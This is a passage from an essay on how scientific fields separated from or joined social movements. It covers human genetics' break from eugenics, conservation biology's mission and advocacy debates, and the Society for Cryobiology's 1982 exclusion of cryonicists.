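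In the short run, the disgrace of eugenics harmed human genetics. Eugenicists had dominated the subject from the start, so its reputation suffered with theirs, and Ludmerer argues that this discouraged research through the 1930s. He credits the field's recovery partly to steady progress in the 1940s and partly to the atomic bomb, which made the public anxious about radiation and mutations. American geneticists met "with trepidation" in December 1947 to discuss founding the American Society of Human Genetics (ASHG), according to *From the President's Desk*, an account of the meeting by Nelson, a later ASHG president.

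### New names in London, Uppsala and New York

Penrose took over the Galton chair in 1945 and disliked its title so much that he avoided the "Department of Eugenics" notepaper. In 1954 he renamed the *Annals of Eugenics* the *Annals of Human Genetics*, explaining that in recent years it had published almost nothing but human genetics. Renaming the department took longer because administrators dreaded the legal complications of altering Galton's bequest. In 1961 Penrose was still complaining to the university's provost about the "stigma of eugenics", a phrase that *Confronting the Stigma of Perfection* (Ramsden, 2006) takes from the historian Daniel Kevles. By 1963 he headed a Department of Human Genetics and Biometry.

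The work in London changed before the name did. Penrose moved the laboratory from pedigrees and surveys to medical and biological experiments, and he held that the purpose of genetics was to treat and prevent disease. *Race biology*, a history of Nordic genetics, describes a similar change in Sweden, where one director turned the state institute for race biology towards human genetics. Under his successor, it became a department of human genetics at Uppsala University in 1959.

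In New York the order of events was less clear. Frederick Osborn, a wealthy self-taught student of population, signed a 1938 notice asking members of the Eugenics Research Association to rename it the Association for Research in Human Heredity. The American Eugenics Society (AES), which Osborn also led, kept its name until 1972, when it became the Society for the Study of Social Biology, according to the American Philosophical Society's *Guide to the Genetics Collections at the APS*. Some accounts give 1973, when its journal announced the change. Osborn explained that people would make eugenic changes for other reasons, and that "tying a eugenic label on them would more often hinder than help".

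Under Osborn, the society had changed in more than name. He rejected the doctrine that some classes and races are genetically superior. The society's membership fell from 1,260 in the 1930s, mostly rich people without scientific training, to about 400 in the 1960s, drawn from science and medicine. But the hope of improving heredity remained. Ramsden shows that Osborn expected contraception to reduce births among the less successful, whom eugenicists still assumed to be genetically worse off, without anyone having to raise the "eugenic question".

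### The same people and some of the same money

When ASHG examined its history in 2023, it found that nine of its presidents had served as directors or presidents of the AES before it was renamed in 1972, three of them while also leading ASHG. Several had supported sterilisation. Franz Kallmann, ASHG's president in 1952, had advocated compulsory sterilisation for people with schizophrenia and even their healthy relatives. Kallmann had fled Nazi Germany, yet *A Selective Amnesia* (2020), an article on the genetic counsellors' blog The DNA Exchange, reports that he collaborated with Nazi colleagues through the 1940s. He sat on the AES board from the mid-1950s until his death in 1965. Another president, Nash Herndon, carried out involuntary sterilisations for North Carolina's state programme.

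The American Society of Human Genetics (ASHG) found no activity or position of its own that had directly helped the eugenics movement, but it also found no record of a firm attempt to keep eugenicists out. The Edinburgh anatomists did more to separate their field from phrenology. ASHG's founders wanted to restore the credibility of human genetics through sound research, but they recruited from a small profession in which eugenicists were common. The DNA Exchange's *Selective Amnesia, Part 2* argues that Kallmann and Herndon were not isolated holdovers.

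Some geneticists refused to join the AES. James Neel, a leading human geneticist of the post-war years, declined Osborn's invitation in December 1953. He wrote that he did "not question the objectives of the Society", but he doubted that it was time to carry them out and disliked what the word "eugenics" had come to suggest.

Eugenics and medical genetics also remained linked through funding. In the 1950s the AES received offices and funds from the Population Council, a Rockefeller-backed body that studied population growth. Osborn, the council's vice-president and later its president, used his position to secure limited funds for fellowships, conferences and training in medical genetics. Madge Macklin, a later ASHG president, had introduced the term "medical genetics" at the Third International Eugenics Congress in 1932, apparently independently of the British biologist Lancelot Hogben,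 a fierce critic of eugenics. The DNA Exchange reproduces a passage from her paper in which she hoped that doctors who understood heredity would support schemes to reduce the cost of "caring for the hereditary defective".

Genetic counselling, in which a specialist advises people on the risk of passing on a disease, is the best place to look for a change in the field's aims. A counsellor can try to reduce the number of disabled children in the population, or can help a couple reach their own decision. Resta and Paul (2023) point out in *The American Society of Human Genetics Struggles to Face Its Past* that until the 1980s most studies judged counselling by its effect on the incidence of disability or on clients' decisions to have children. The use of these measures suggests that the field had not fully given up the aim of influencing the population's heredity.

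Professional societies were late to state the newer aim officially. The German Society of Human Genetics declared at its first congress in 1989 that its standard was the welfare of the individual and the family, according to *Historical awareness and historical responsibility in German human genetics*. ASHG published a statement against coercive limits on reproduction in 1999, 51 years after its founding. Penrose and some other geneticists had held these views much earlier, but the dates suggest that the profession as a whole did not agree on whose interests it served until a generation after it changed its name.

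### What became easier, and what became harder

The field gained a place in medicine. Penrose's laboratory attracted trainees from Britain, the United States and continental Europe. Geneticists could help hospitals and health departments, for example by advising on screening newborns for phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder that can cause intellectual disability. They narrowed their public ambition from improving humanity to preventing and treating disease, which made the field far more credible.

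Questions about inherited differences between social groups became risky. In 1947 the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky told Dunn, half joking, that nothing was left but to withdraw into "a good ivory tower" and come out only with great caution. Demographers, who study births, deaths and migration, defined their subject as a social science and left heredity out. By 1965 three researchers who wanted to bring demographers and geneticists together found them "abysmally ignorant of each other's fields". The AES tried to remedy this with five conferences at Princeton between 1964 and 1969.

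Other people took up the questions that human geneticists avoided. In the 1960s the physicist William Shockley and the psychologist Arthur Jensen, neither of whom had training in genetics, argued that heredity explained the lower average IQ scores of Black Americans. Opponents of school integration used Jensen's work. Neel and two other past or future leaders of ASHG published a scientific reply to such claims in 1967, but the society itself issued none. Members of its Social Issues Committee decided that they "could not categorically state that Jensen is wrong". Scientific caution may have been part of the reason, since the evidence on group differences was poor, but they could have said so. This history still hampers research on behaviour. *Genetic and Environmental Variation in Continuous Phenotypes in the ABCD Study®* partly attributes the small number of non-white participants in behavioural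 and psychiatric genetics to it.

### Break or continuity

In Ludmerer's account, geneticists repudiated the pseudoscience of eugenics, and researchers then rebuilt human genetics on better foundations. Kevles writes that "eugenics" became virtually a dirty word after the Holocaust. ASHG's 2023 report likewise says that public support for eugenics collapsed once people learned what the Nazis had done.

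Resta and Paul reply that the dates do not fit. Sterilisation continued after the war, and North Carolina increased it. Eminent scientists, including Francis Crick and Linus Pauling, kept arguing for control over human reproduction, in some cases into the 1970s. Resta and Paul also object to ASHG describing its first president, Hermann Muller, as a critic of eugenics. Muller did attack its class and race prejudice in 1932, but he also proposed inseminating large numbers of women with the sperm of outstanding men. In his 1949 presidential address, he suggested that the 3 percent of people with the most harmful mutations should voluntarily have no children.

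Fisher kept the eugenics movement's beliefs after leaving its organisation, whereas Penrose rejected them while holding the movement's chair. Bodmer, Bailey, Charlesworth and colleagues (2021), in *The outstanding scientist, R.A. Fisher*, stress that Fisher lost patience with the Eugenics Society because it ignored scientific advice. Aylward and colleagues accept this but note that he never gave up the cause. In 1948 he wrote a reference for Otmar von Verschuer, a geneticist with Nazi ties, saying that the Nazis had sincerely wished to benefit "the German racial stock".

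Much of the disagreement depends on the definition of eugenics. If it means state control over who may have children, most geneticists had abandoned it by the end of the century. Prenatal testing may continue it, however, if the definition includes private choices made under social pressure, and *Disability, Genetic Counseling, and Medical Education* treats the relationship as something genetic counsellors still have to face. Resta and Paul do not insist on the broader definition, but they object that people who say the Holocaust ended eugenics are assuming the narrower one without acknowledging it.

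The historians who argue for continuity have the better evidence about people and beliefs between 1945 and about 1970. Nazi crimes made the word "eugenics" unusable in much of science faster than they changed what geneticists wanted. But Ludmerer is right that prominent geneticists had turned against the organised movement before the war, and the institutions they built afterwards did not depend on its donors or journals.

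## Conservation biology and environmentalism

Conservation biologists wrote environmentalism, the movement to protect nature from human damage, into the definition of their field, whereas geneticists spent decades distancing themselves from eugenics, which had become a disgrace. Conservation biologists were under less pressure to separate from their movement because environmentalism has never fallen into the same disrepute. Even so, American ecologists had already separated science from campaigning once, forty years before conservation biologists had their own society.

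### The ecologists who voted against lobbying

Victor Shelford, an animal ecologist, helped found the Ecological Society of America and became its first president. In 1917 the society set up a committee under him to preserve natural areas for study. The committee picked out 600 wilderness areas in North America, according to the University of Illinois' *Victor E. Shelford pioneered the study of animal ecology* (2023). Its members had a professional interest in preserving these areas, since ecologists need an unploughed prairie to learn how a prairie works. *The American Society for Mammalogy, the Ecological Society of America* (Pritchard, 2021) describes such efforts as attempts to preserve "the very essence of their research".

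At first the committee only listed places. By 1936 Shelford was leading a fight against a bill to open Alaska's Glacier Bay National Monument to mining. He met the Park Service in Washington and posted hundreds of letters asking other organisations to protest to Congress. He also thought the ESA was stingy, complaining that it had paid less than 30 percent of the $3,996 that two of its committees had spent over 18 years (Miyanishi 2014, *ESA's Third Decade*). In 1944 he asked for the preservation committee to have formal autonomy and the right to raise its own funds.

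Other members wanted the ESA to do research and leave campaigning to others. Shelford sent out a questionnaire, and according to *History of the Ecologists' Union* (Dexter 1978), a vast majority of respondents supported an active programme. But the society had not approved the questionnaire, and people who cared about preservation were probably the most likely to return it. In an official postal ballot in 1945, members voted 213 to 115 to restrict the committee. It could still give information and advice but could not take "direct action designed to influence legislation". The society's executive argued that a new council of conservation organisations could do the lobbying, with the ESA as a scientific adviser.

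Accounts differ on who ended the committee. The Nature Conservancy's *Our History* says the society dissolved the committee to stay focused on research. But Dexter found that the chairmen of the preservation committees resigned and recommended closing them, and Miyanishi (2014), in *ESA's Fourth Decade*, agrees that the committee asked to be dissolved. In 1946 Shelford and his allies formed the Ecologists' Union, which renamed itself The Nature Conservancy in 1950. It is now the world's largest non-governmental conservation organisation, with more than a million members.

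Both sides did well after the split. The ESA promised the new group its "fullest cooperation", and the two kept holding their annual meetings together. In 1955 the ESA wrote into its revised rules that no official group within the society should lobby. Its membership stayed at about 700 from 1942 to 1947, then grew to 1,248 by 1955. The society had also appointed a committee to recruit scientists, so this growth is poor evidence that giving up lobbying attracted them, but it suggests that the split did no lasting harm.

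The vote looks like boundary work, but Miyanishi leaves open whether members wanted to protect their scientific credibility or were responding to the rules on tax-deductible donations.

### Soulé's crisis discipline

Ecologists found it hard to stay separate once environmentalism became a mass movement. After Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962), a book about the damage pesticides do, the public wanted to hear from ecologists whether or not they wanted to speak. By the early 1980s, some population biologists thought that giving advice was not enough.

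Michael Soulé was a biologist who had recently returned to university life after five years at a Buddhist monastery. Conservation Works' *A New Definition of Conservation* describes how he telephoned the ecologist Stuart Pimm to invite him to a meeting about conservation in Ann Arbor, Michigan. "What's that?" Pimm asked. Soulé replied that whatever it was, Pimm was already doing it. At the meeting, in May 1985, attendees founded the Society for Conservation Biology and elected Soulé president.

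A few months later Soulé (1985), in *What is Conservation Biology?*, called the subject a "crisis discipline", whose practitioners "must act before knowing all the facts". He wrote that it is related to the rest of biology as surgery is to physiology. His example was western New Guinea, where logging and settlement were moving so fast that Indonesia's government drew up a system of national parks without waiting for full surveys. No biologist had ever visited two of the largest areas proposed. Later expeditions confirmed that the areas held species found nowhere else, and by then development had made it impossible to change the boundaries much.

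Foresters and fisheries biologists also gave practical advice under time pressure. Soulé distinguished his field from theirs by its purpose. They mostly managed a few valuable species for human use, whereas conservation biologists wanted to keep whole communities of species going for the long term. He set out that purpose in four "normative postulates", or statements of value:

1. **Diversity of organisms is good.** It follows that the untimely extinction of species and populations is bad. Soulé did not object to natural extinction, which the evolution of new species usually offsets.
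2. **Ecological complexity is good.** A city's parks and gardens may contain more kinds of tree than the forest they replaced, but much the same plants grow in Sydney, Athens and San Diego. Soulé preferred the wild version.
3. **Evolution is good.** People should therefore leave as many undisturbed habitats as possible in which it can continue.
4. **Biotic diversity has intrinsic value.** Species are worth keeping even if they are of no use to anyone. Soulé called this the most fundamental of the four.

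Soulé acknowledged that these postulates were not findings. He wrote that the first "cannot be tested or proven", and that even if a loss of species turned land into desert, it would not follow logically that the desert was bad. The eugenicists, by contrast, had usually presented their preferences as results of biology. Because Soulé kept his values separate from his science, a scientist could reject his fourth postulate and still use his genetics.

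Soulé also distinguished conservation biology from animal welfare. In his view, conservation biologists protect natural processes rather than the welfare of individual animals, so they should not help a wounded rabbit unless it belongs to a very small population. He wanted conservation and animal welfare to stay politically separate as well.

### What the mission did to the research

The mission led conservation biologists to study small populations. An ecologist studying how nature normally works has little reason to pick a species with forty members left, but a conservation biologist gives that species priority. Small populations can die out through bad luck alone. If a species is down to ten animals, they may all happen to be male, or one hard winter may kill them. Soulé estimated that the danger from such accidents rises steeply once a population falls below a threshold of between 10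 and 30.

Genetic damage begins at larger population sizes. Geneticists measure a population by its "effective" size, Nₑ, which is roughly the number of animals that contribute equally to the next generation and is usually smaller than the head count. After t generations, a population keeps on average a fraction (1 − 1/(2Nₑ))ᵗ of its genetic variation. A population with an effective size of 50 loses 1 percent per generation and about 18 percent in 20 generations, while one with an effective size of 500 loses 2 percent in 20 generations. Soulé expected inbreeding to harm populations with an effective size of less than 50 to 100.

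Zoos could turn this into a plan. Soulé and colleagues calculated how many animals a breeding programme needs to keep 90 percent of a species' variation for 200 years. For an animal with a ten-year generation, 200 years is 20 generations, and an effective population size of about 95 is enough. For one with a two-year generation, it is about 475. The full calculation also accounts for how many animals the programme starts with and how fast they multiply. The formula comes from biology, but people had to choose the targets of 90 percent and 200 years, and the mission guided that choice.

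Population viability analysis extended the idea to the wild. Researchers estimate how likely a population of a given size is to survive, allowing for chance variation in births, deaths and sex ratio and for good and bad years in the environment. The early estimates of a safe size were very large. The US Forest Service had begun to build the method into its planning by 1985, before the field had a journal.

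The design of nature reserves became a third topic. Ecologists knew from studies of islands that small, isolated places lose species and seldom regain them, and a park surrounded by farmland is much like an island. They disagreed about whether to protect one large area or several small ones. Soulé reported a consensus that several small sites can hold as many species as one large site if species can spread between them, but that species generally die out faster in the small sites. The better choice therefore depends on whether a planner wants the most species now or the fewest extinctions later.

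This agenda mostly left out people. Soulé did write that planners of national parks should consider indigenous peoples, the local economy and the forgone profits from logging. But none of his four postulates mentions human welfare, an omission that critics raised 27 years later.

### Recruits and sceptics

The society started its journal, *Conservation Biology*, in 1987, and more than 200 people came to its first annual meeting that June. Reflections on Papers Past's *Revisiting Soule 1985* (2021) reports that thousands of professionals worldwide now call themselves conservation biologists and that many journals are devoted to the subject. Students who wanted to save species no longer had to choose between campaigning and earning a doctorate. Soulé had offered this when he described the field as a constructive outlet for academics' concern.

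Most of the founders were already established ecologists and evolutionary biologists, and Pimm was one of several prominent ecologists who supported the society. In Frickel and Gross's theory, new scientific movements tend to appear when high-status thinkers have a grievance, and these thinkers had one about the state of the planet. Both conservation organizations and science funders paid for field work. Soulé's list of funders includes the World Wildlife Fund, the New York Zoological Society and the National Science Foundation, which pays for basic research in the United States.

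Wildlife biologists gave conservation biology its coolest reception. Many worked for state agencies that relied on money from hunting licences and a tax on hunting and fishing equipment, and they had been managing animals for decades. According to Conservation Works, they wondered whether the newcomers with doctorates thought their existing principles and tools were not good enough. They resented the suggestion that nobody had been doing the science, though most of them shared much of the newcomers' cause.

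### Advocacy in the journal

Scientists who agreed on a mission still disagreed about how to pursue it. Erica Fleishman became the fourth editor-in-chief of *Conservation Biology* on 1 January 2010, having edited 64 issues of the newsletter of the Society for Conservation Biology (2009). The society removed her in 2012, and news reports at the time connected this with her practice of asking authors to cut policy advocacy from research papers.

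If that was the reason, the dispute was narrower than it sounds. A paper might show that logging roads halve the number of owls in a forest and end by urging the government to close the roads. The drop in owls is a finding, but the recommendation also depends on what the roads are worth to other people, which the paper did not examine. An editor could cut the recommendation and still want to save the owls. The opposing argument is that a crisis discipline exists to give such advice, as doctors recommend a treatment after a trial, and that readers can tell a result from a recommendation. Both positions are compatible with Soulé's paper, which called for openness about values but gave no rule for where in an article to state them.

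The society has stayed politically active since. In November 2025, its North American section asked followers to publicize the Roadless Area Conservation Act before a hearing and gave them a toolkit to help (SCB North America, 2025), which the ESA's 1955 rules would have forbidden.

A case from peer review is more worrying because it concerns evidence. In 2013 the Canadian ecologist Mark Vellend sent *Nature* a paper that combined many earlier surveys of plants. Ecologists had long assumed that the worldwide loss of species was also reducing the number found in any one place, but Vellend's data did not show this local decline. According to the journalist Keith Kloor, quoted in Forest Policy Pub's *Science advocacy and keeping to the dominant disciplinary narrative* (2017), one reviewer thought the paper had to meet a higher standard for acceptance because of its "large policy implications"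 and how the media might interpret them.

Another leading journal, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, published the paper later that year. Some ecologists then argued that the survey sites did not fairly represent the world's land, so there were good scientific grounds for caution, but the reviewer's stated objection was to the paper's policy implications. A finding that supported the case for conservation would also have had policy implications, and it is hard to imagine a reviewer objecting to those. A single review does not show how often this happens, though.

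### Whether advocacy costs scientists their credibility

Scientists who avoid advocacy often say they are worried about losing public trust. *Advocacy*, a study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, distinguishes this worry from a second, that colleagues will doubt an advocate's ability to produce objective knowledge. Researchers have tested the first worry much more than the second, and mostly with climate scientists, so the results apply to conservation biologists only by analogy.

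John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University ran the best-known experiment in the summer of 2014 and published it in 2017. As one of them explains in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public’s trust?*, they asked over 1,200 American adults to read a short biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr. Dave Wilson, and a single Facebook post by him. Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests* reports that the post had six versions with different levels of advocacy. The mildest only described a scientific finding, and the strongest called for a particular policy.

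According to ScienceBlog's *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists*, five of the six versions did no harm to the credibility of Wilson or of climate scientists in general. Readers tolerated even a call to limit carbon dioxide from power plants, and rated Wilson less credible only when he recommended building more nuclear power stations. This suggests that people object to some policies more than to advocacy itself, but the study used only one post about each policy, so it could not test that idea properly.

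In *Controversy matters*, Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) tested whether advocating a policy damages a scientist's credibility. They gave 2,453 American adults a newspaper article by a Dr. Wilson about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. In it he described the risks, proposed a mild measure such as warning signs, or proposed a compulsory one. When he called for a law requiring annual flu vaccination for everyone, his credibility fell by 0.38 points on an eight-point scale. A mild proposal on climate change raised it by 0.29 points, and both kinds of proposal on severe weather raised it. On marijuana, neither proposal made a significant difference. The compulsory climate policy had no measurable effect, so controversy alone does not predict a loss of credibility.

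*Out of the labs and into the streets* (Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron, 2025) tested how scientists' involvement in a protest affects their credibility and public support for the cause. In the study, 2,856 Americans read about a protest against oil and gas drilling, either a legal march or an act of civil disobedience. In some versions no scientist appeared, in others an environmental scientist endorsed the protest, and in others the scientist joined it. Joining did not reduce the scientist's credibility. It also did not increase support for the policy or the protesters, which weakens the main argument for taking part.

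The most recent results are less favorable to activists. In *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism*, Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026) showed each participant two scientists, only one of them an activist. In the first study, with 491 Americans, the activist went to rallies and wrote to politicians, while the other scientist gave public lectures and talked to the media. Participants rated the activist slightly less competent (5.44 against 5.65 on a seven-point scale) but agreed with the two scientists' messages about equally.

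The second study, with 636 people, compared an activist scientist who had been arrested while blocking trains with a scientist who taught and did research. Participants rated their confidence in the activist's findings at 6.71 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 8.15 for the other scientist's. They also trusted the activist's whole field less, rating it 5.13 out of 7, compared with 5.52. After reading about the activist, they said they were less inclined to change their own behaviour.

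The two most recent papers conflict less than they seem to. Dablander and colleagues compared the credibility of a scientist who joined a protest with that of one who endorsed it, so both had taken sides. Thürmer and colleagues compared an activist with a scientist who did not protest at all. Each of their participants also saw both, which may have made the difference more noticeable than it would be in a newspaper. Advocacy in print seems to do little harm to scientists' credibility with the American public unless the remedy is unpopular. Breaking the law does more harm, some of it to colleagues who did not take part.

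None of these researchers tracked trust over years or asked what happens when people associate a whole discipline with a cause, as they have with conservation biology since 1985.

### A quarrel over ambition

In 2012 the fiercest attack on Soulé's programme came from within conservation. It was written by Peter Kareiva, chief scientist of The Nature Conservancy, the organisation that Shelford's group had become, and the ecologist Michelle Marvier. Their title, *What is Conservation Science?* (Kareiva and Marvier, 2012), changed one word of Soulé's *What is Conservation Biology?* They argued that conservation has to include people because people now dominate the whole planet. They said conservationists should work on farmed and logged land as well as in parks, cooperate with companies, and try to improve human lives while protecting species.

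Soulé replied in 2013 that this did not deserve to be called conservation, because it would replace the protection of biological diversity with a humanitarian programme based on economic growth. He could have handled most of his objections to their ecology as ordinary scientific disagreements, but he was also defending the field's largest stated goal. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Battle for the Soul of Conservation Science* describes the two men on stage before an audience of young ecologists who knew that their field faced a choice about its direction.

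Each side could accuse the other of aiming too low. Traditional conservationists want to protect more land, and many of them call for protecting at least half of the Earth's land and sea. Advocates of the "new conservation" want conservation to benefit more people, and think that a movement which offers people nothing will lose their support. The two sides disagree partly about how many species would survive if usefulness were the main argument for protecting them, which nobody knows. A wetland that cleans a city's water is easy to defend on those grounds, but a rare snail may have no use. They also disagree about Soulé's fourth postulate, that biological diversity has intrinsic value, which evidence about species survival can't settle.

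A survey of conservationists can at least show how many take each side. Sandbrook, Fisher and colleagues (2019), in *The global conservation movement is diverse but not divided*, collected answers from 9,264 practitioners and academics in 149 countries between March 2017 and May 2018. Respondents rated 38 statements on a seven-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The researchers looked for statements that people tended to answer alike and found three groups of them, which they treated as separate dimensions of opinion:

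| Dimension | What it concerns | Share of respondents opposed |
|---|---|---|
| People-centred conservation | The role of people as participants and stakeholders | 5.4% |
| Science-led ecocentrism | The role of science in conserving species and ecosystems | 2.3% |
| Conservation through capitalism | Companies, markets and economic language | 28.1% |

Sandbrook and colleagues found that respondents' answers formed one cluster, rather than the two expected if the field had divided into Kareiva's camp and Soulé's. The great majority favoured both people-centred conservation and science-led ecocentrism, which the leading figures had often treated as alternatives. Respondents were more divided over markets, and the most polarising statement was that it is acceptable to displace people to make space for protected areas.

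Conservationists from Africa, Asia and South and Central America were more in favour of people-centred conservation, while those from North America and Oceania leaned most strongly towards science-led ecocentrism. Senior North Americans had conducted most of the public quarrel, so it poorly represented the profession's views, especially in the countries where most species live.

The survey probably makes the field look more united than it is. Its respondents were recruited through mailing lists and social media, which over-represented highly educated people from rich and English-speaking countries. They could also agree with every statement. Most conservationists will endorse both saving species and helping people, but a park manager who can afford only one has to choose, and Sandbrook and colleagues did not ask what respondents would do then.

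### How far the field has separated

Conservation biologists have their own journals, degrees and professional standards, and many are paid with public money. In those respects they no longer depend on environmentalists, but the two groups never separated in their aims. The mission of the Society for Conservation Biology (2026) is still "to advance the science and practice of conserving Earth's biological diversity", which few environmentalists would dispute. Some would like alignment research to become a mission-driven discipline of this kind.

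Conservation biology has become less insistent about why diversity matters. In Washington State, the zoologist Fred Koontz, a member of the state wildlife commission, proposed a definition of conservation that included the "intrinsic value of non-human nature". Hunters and fishers took the phrase as a threat when it appeared in a draft policy in 2023, and Koontz resigned. The North American section of the Society for Conservation Biology then spent ten months developing a definition, which its board approved in January 2026, according to *SCBNA Develops New Definition of Conservation* (2026). The definition refers to safeguarding nature's "value", which the Nelson Institute's *Conservation Defined* explains as covering both intrinsic value and usefulness. Intrinsic value, which Soulé considered the field's most fundamental postulate, is now one of two accepted reasons for conservation.

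The field's openly stated mission brought it recruits, a clear agenda and results that zoos and governments could use. It is uncertain how much of this required joining science to the cause. The Nature Conservancy and the ESA both prospered separately, and some of the theory behind reserve design and viability analysis came from ecologists who were simply interested in islands. But most of the scientists who applied that theory to endangered species shared Soulé's purpose.

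The public seems to tolerate a good deal of advocacy from scientists, so the greater risk is in how conservation biologists judge one another's work. When almost all reviewers want the same outcome, they may accept a weak paper that supports it and hold a sound paper that does not to a higher standard. Stating the field's mission openly helps outsiders watch for this bias but does not remove it.

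## Cryobiology and the exclusion of cryonics

Conservation biologists welcomed people who shared their movement's cause, but cryobiologists rewrote their society's rules so that they could expel people who promoted freezing the dead. Yet in the 1960s, some cryobiologists had advised these people and taken their money.

Cryobiology is the study of how living cells, tissues and organisms respond to cold, and of how to store them at low temperatures and recover them alive. Cryonics is the practice of cooling people after legal death and storing them, usually in liquid nitrogen at −196 °C, in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Cryobiologists can test a method by warming the specimen and checking whether it still works, while cryonicists have to leave that test to people in the future.

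Cryonics did not incubate cryobiology. Biologists were already preserving fowl sperm with glycerol in 1949, according to Han, Rao and colleagues (2023), *Vitrification and nanowarming enable long-term organ cryopreservation and life-sustaining kidney transplantation*. Robert Ettinger, who launched cryonics, published *The Prospect of Immortality* in 1964, the year cryobiologists founded the Society for Cryobiology. The two groups developed in parallel, so their quarrel is a contrast case in which a science excluded a neighbouring movement it had never depended on.

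### Shared advice and money

The fullest account of the quarrel is *Cold War* (1991) by Mike Darwin, a former president of Alcor, a leading cryonics organisation. Darwin calls himself one of the "generals" on the cryonics side and warns readers about his prejudices. Parts of his story depend on private conversations and unnamed informants, but he also quotes letters and minutes from the Society's officers, which are better evidence.

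In July 1968 the Cryonics Society of New York had to freeze its first patient without warning. Its secretary recalled more than twenty years later telephoning the cryobiologist Arthur Rowe and getting practical advice on protective chemicals and temperatures. In December 1968 Rowe wrote to wish Ettinger "continued success". Rowe later became president of the Society for Cryobiology and often told reporters that reviving a frozen person would be like turning hamburger back into a cow.

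Other cryobiologists went further. Armand Karow accepted a grant from the New York group for his work on freezing rat hearts and wrote a column in its newsletter for nearly two years. John Baust, another future president of the Society, took money from two Texas millionaires for research related to cryonics. In March 1969 five cryobiologists, including Karow, sat on the scientific advisory council of the Cryonics Societies of America.

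By early 1970, Darwin reports, colleagues in the Society had pressed all of them to resign. Karow believed he had lost a place on the editorial board of the Society's journal because of his ties to cryonics, and told Darwin he had "learned his lesson". Cryonicists could offer little to make up for such losses. In 1974 the cryobiologist Jerome Sherman proposed a study of how well their freezing methods worked, but they turned it down because they lacked the money. Some early cryonicists thought a richer movement could have bought cryobiologists' support, or at least their silence.

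### The 1982 bylaw

In June 1981 Sherman invited Darwin to show slides of cryonics procedures at the Society's annual meeting in St. Louis. About 15 people watched. A cryobiologist sympathetic to cryonics later told Darwin that rumours of photographs of severed heads had spread among the officers, who worried about what would have happened if a reporter had been there.

That September the Society's president, Harold Meryman, drafted a policy on "cadaver freezing". *Society for Cryobiology statements on cryonics*, by the blogger ciphergoth, reproduces this draft and several others. Meryman argued that nobody could learn anything from storing a corpse, and that encouraging people to spend tens of thousands of dollars on it "borders more on fraud than either faith or science". Another draft put the chance of revival at zero. Yet Meryman described the preservation of whole mammals as a possible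 future achievement of cryobiology and defended research towards it, because he wanted to exclude the people freezing the dead without giving up the scientific goal closest to theirs.

Darwin threatened legal action over the word "fraud", and the Society adopted a shorter statement that omitted it and called freezing the dead "an act of faith, not science". The new bylaw took effect on 15 September 1982. Under the Society for Cryobiology's *Bylaws* (1995), two-thirds of the governors could still refuse, suspend or expel anyone whose conduct they considered detrimental, including anyone who promoted "freezing deceased persons in the anticipation of their reanimation". A member facing expulsion was entitled to 14 days' written notice.

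The governors planned to pass the new bylaws at a meeting without a quorum, but the cryonicist Jerry Leaf, a member of the Society, objected and forced a postal ballot. The Alcor newsletter *Cryonics* (1983) reported that 92 percent of voters approved the bylaws and 93 percent approved the policy statement. Only 46 percent of about 395 members voted, so roughly 167 people backed the bylaws. Even so, Darwin accepts that the wish to exclude cryonicists was widespread and not imposed by the leaders.

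The Society's officers gave several reasons. Meryman hoped to draw a clear line between science and "simply mortuary practice", according to a note the newsletter had obtained for an earlier issue (*Cryonics*, 1982). Peter Mazur, a governor and former president, gave the fullest list in a letter to the Society's lawyer a few years later. He thought the cryonicists' approach had no scientific validity, and he objected to the publicity they attracted and the fees they charged. He also feared that association with them would damage cryobiologists' careers, and reported that some younger members had talked of leaving.

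Darwin had answered the scientific objection in a letter to Meryman in April 1982. He compared a cryonicist to a passer-by who starts resuscitation on a lifeless stranger without knowing whether it will work. The comparison is weak, because doctors know that resuscitation sometimes works and the passer-by soon finds out, whereas nobody has revived a cryonics patient. He argued more convincingly that cryonicists learned some things from their patients, for example that glycerol spreads evenly through a human brain. But they learned this while preparing the body, and they would learn nothing more from decades of storage until someone tried to revive it.

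Meryman also objected on moral grounds, which no experiment could have settled. In 1978 he had written to a cryonics supporter that he found the goal of freezing humans "deeply disturbing" and feared that success would do society more harm than good.

### Two abstracts about dogs

The Society's treatment of ordinary research by cryonicists is harder to defend. At its 1985 meeting in Madison, Wisconsin, cryonicists presented work on cooling dogs and replacing their blood with an artificial solution. The work did not involve freezing anybody. The board then voted, with ten in favour and one abstention, not to publish the two abstracts. According to the minutes that Darwin quotes, it did so "on the grounds that publication would be detrimental to the Society". The president and the treasurer defended the work, and the authors agreed to leave out their affiliations and funding sources, but the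 abstracts still did not appear.

In 1989 the Society's vice-president, James Southard, said on American television that reviewers had found the dog work was not genuine science. The minutes mention no scientific fault. The board was judging a result by the conclusions people might draw from it, as did the reviewer who held Mark Vellend's plant survey to a higher standard because of its policy implications.

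In his letter to the lawyer, Mazur also explained how the ban worked in practice. He worried most about publicly known cryonicists, and found those who did sound research the hardest to deal with. Scientists who privately shared the aims of cryonics but otherwise behaved as normal cryobiologists did "not cause us much concern". Despite his hostility, Darwin names nobody whom the Society expelled under the bylaw. He does describe a leading organ researcher whose supervisor, an officer of the Society, threatened in 1981 to fire him over his cryonics membership. The researcher was already wearing his cryonics identity bracelet on his ankle to hide it from colleagues.

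### From freezing to glass

Ice is the main obstacle to storing an organ. When tissue cools slowly, the water outside the cells freezes first and draws water out of them, so the cells shrink and the salts inside become more concentrated. When it cools too fast for the water to escape, ice forms inside the cells. Sperm or blood cells in suspension can survive some ice between them, but in an organ the crystals also damage the vessels and the connections that hold the tissue together.

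Vitrification avoids ice. Researchers replace much of the water with cryoprotectants, chemicals that hinder ice crystals from forming, and cool the tissue so quickly that the remaining liquid hardens into a glass. But cryoprotectants are toxic at the concentrations needed, and ice can still form during rewarming. According to Han and colleagues, tissue usually has to warm about ten times as fast as it had to cool, and an organ that warms unevenly may crack.

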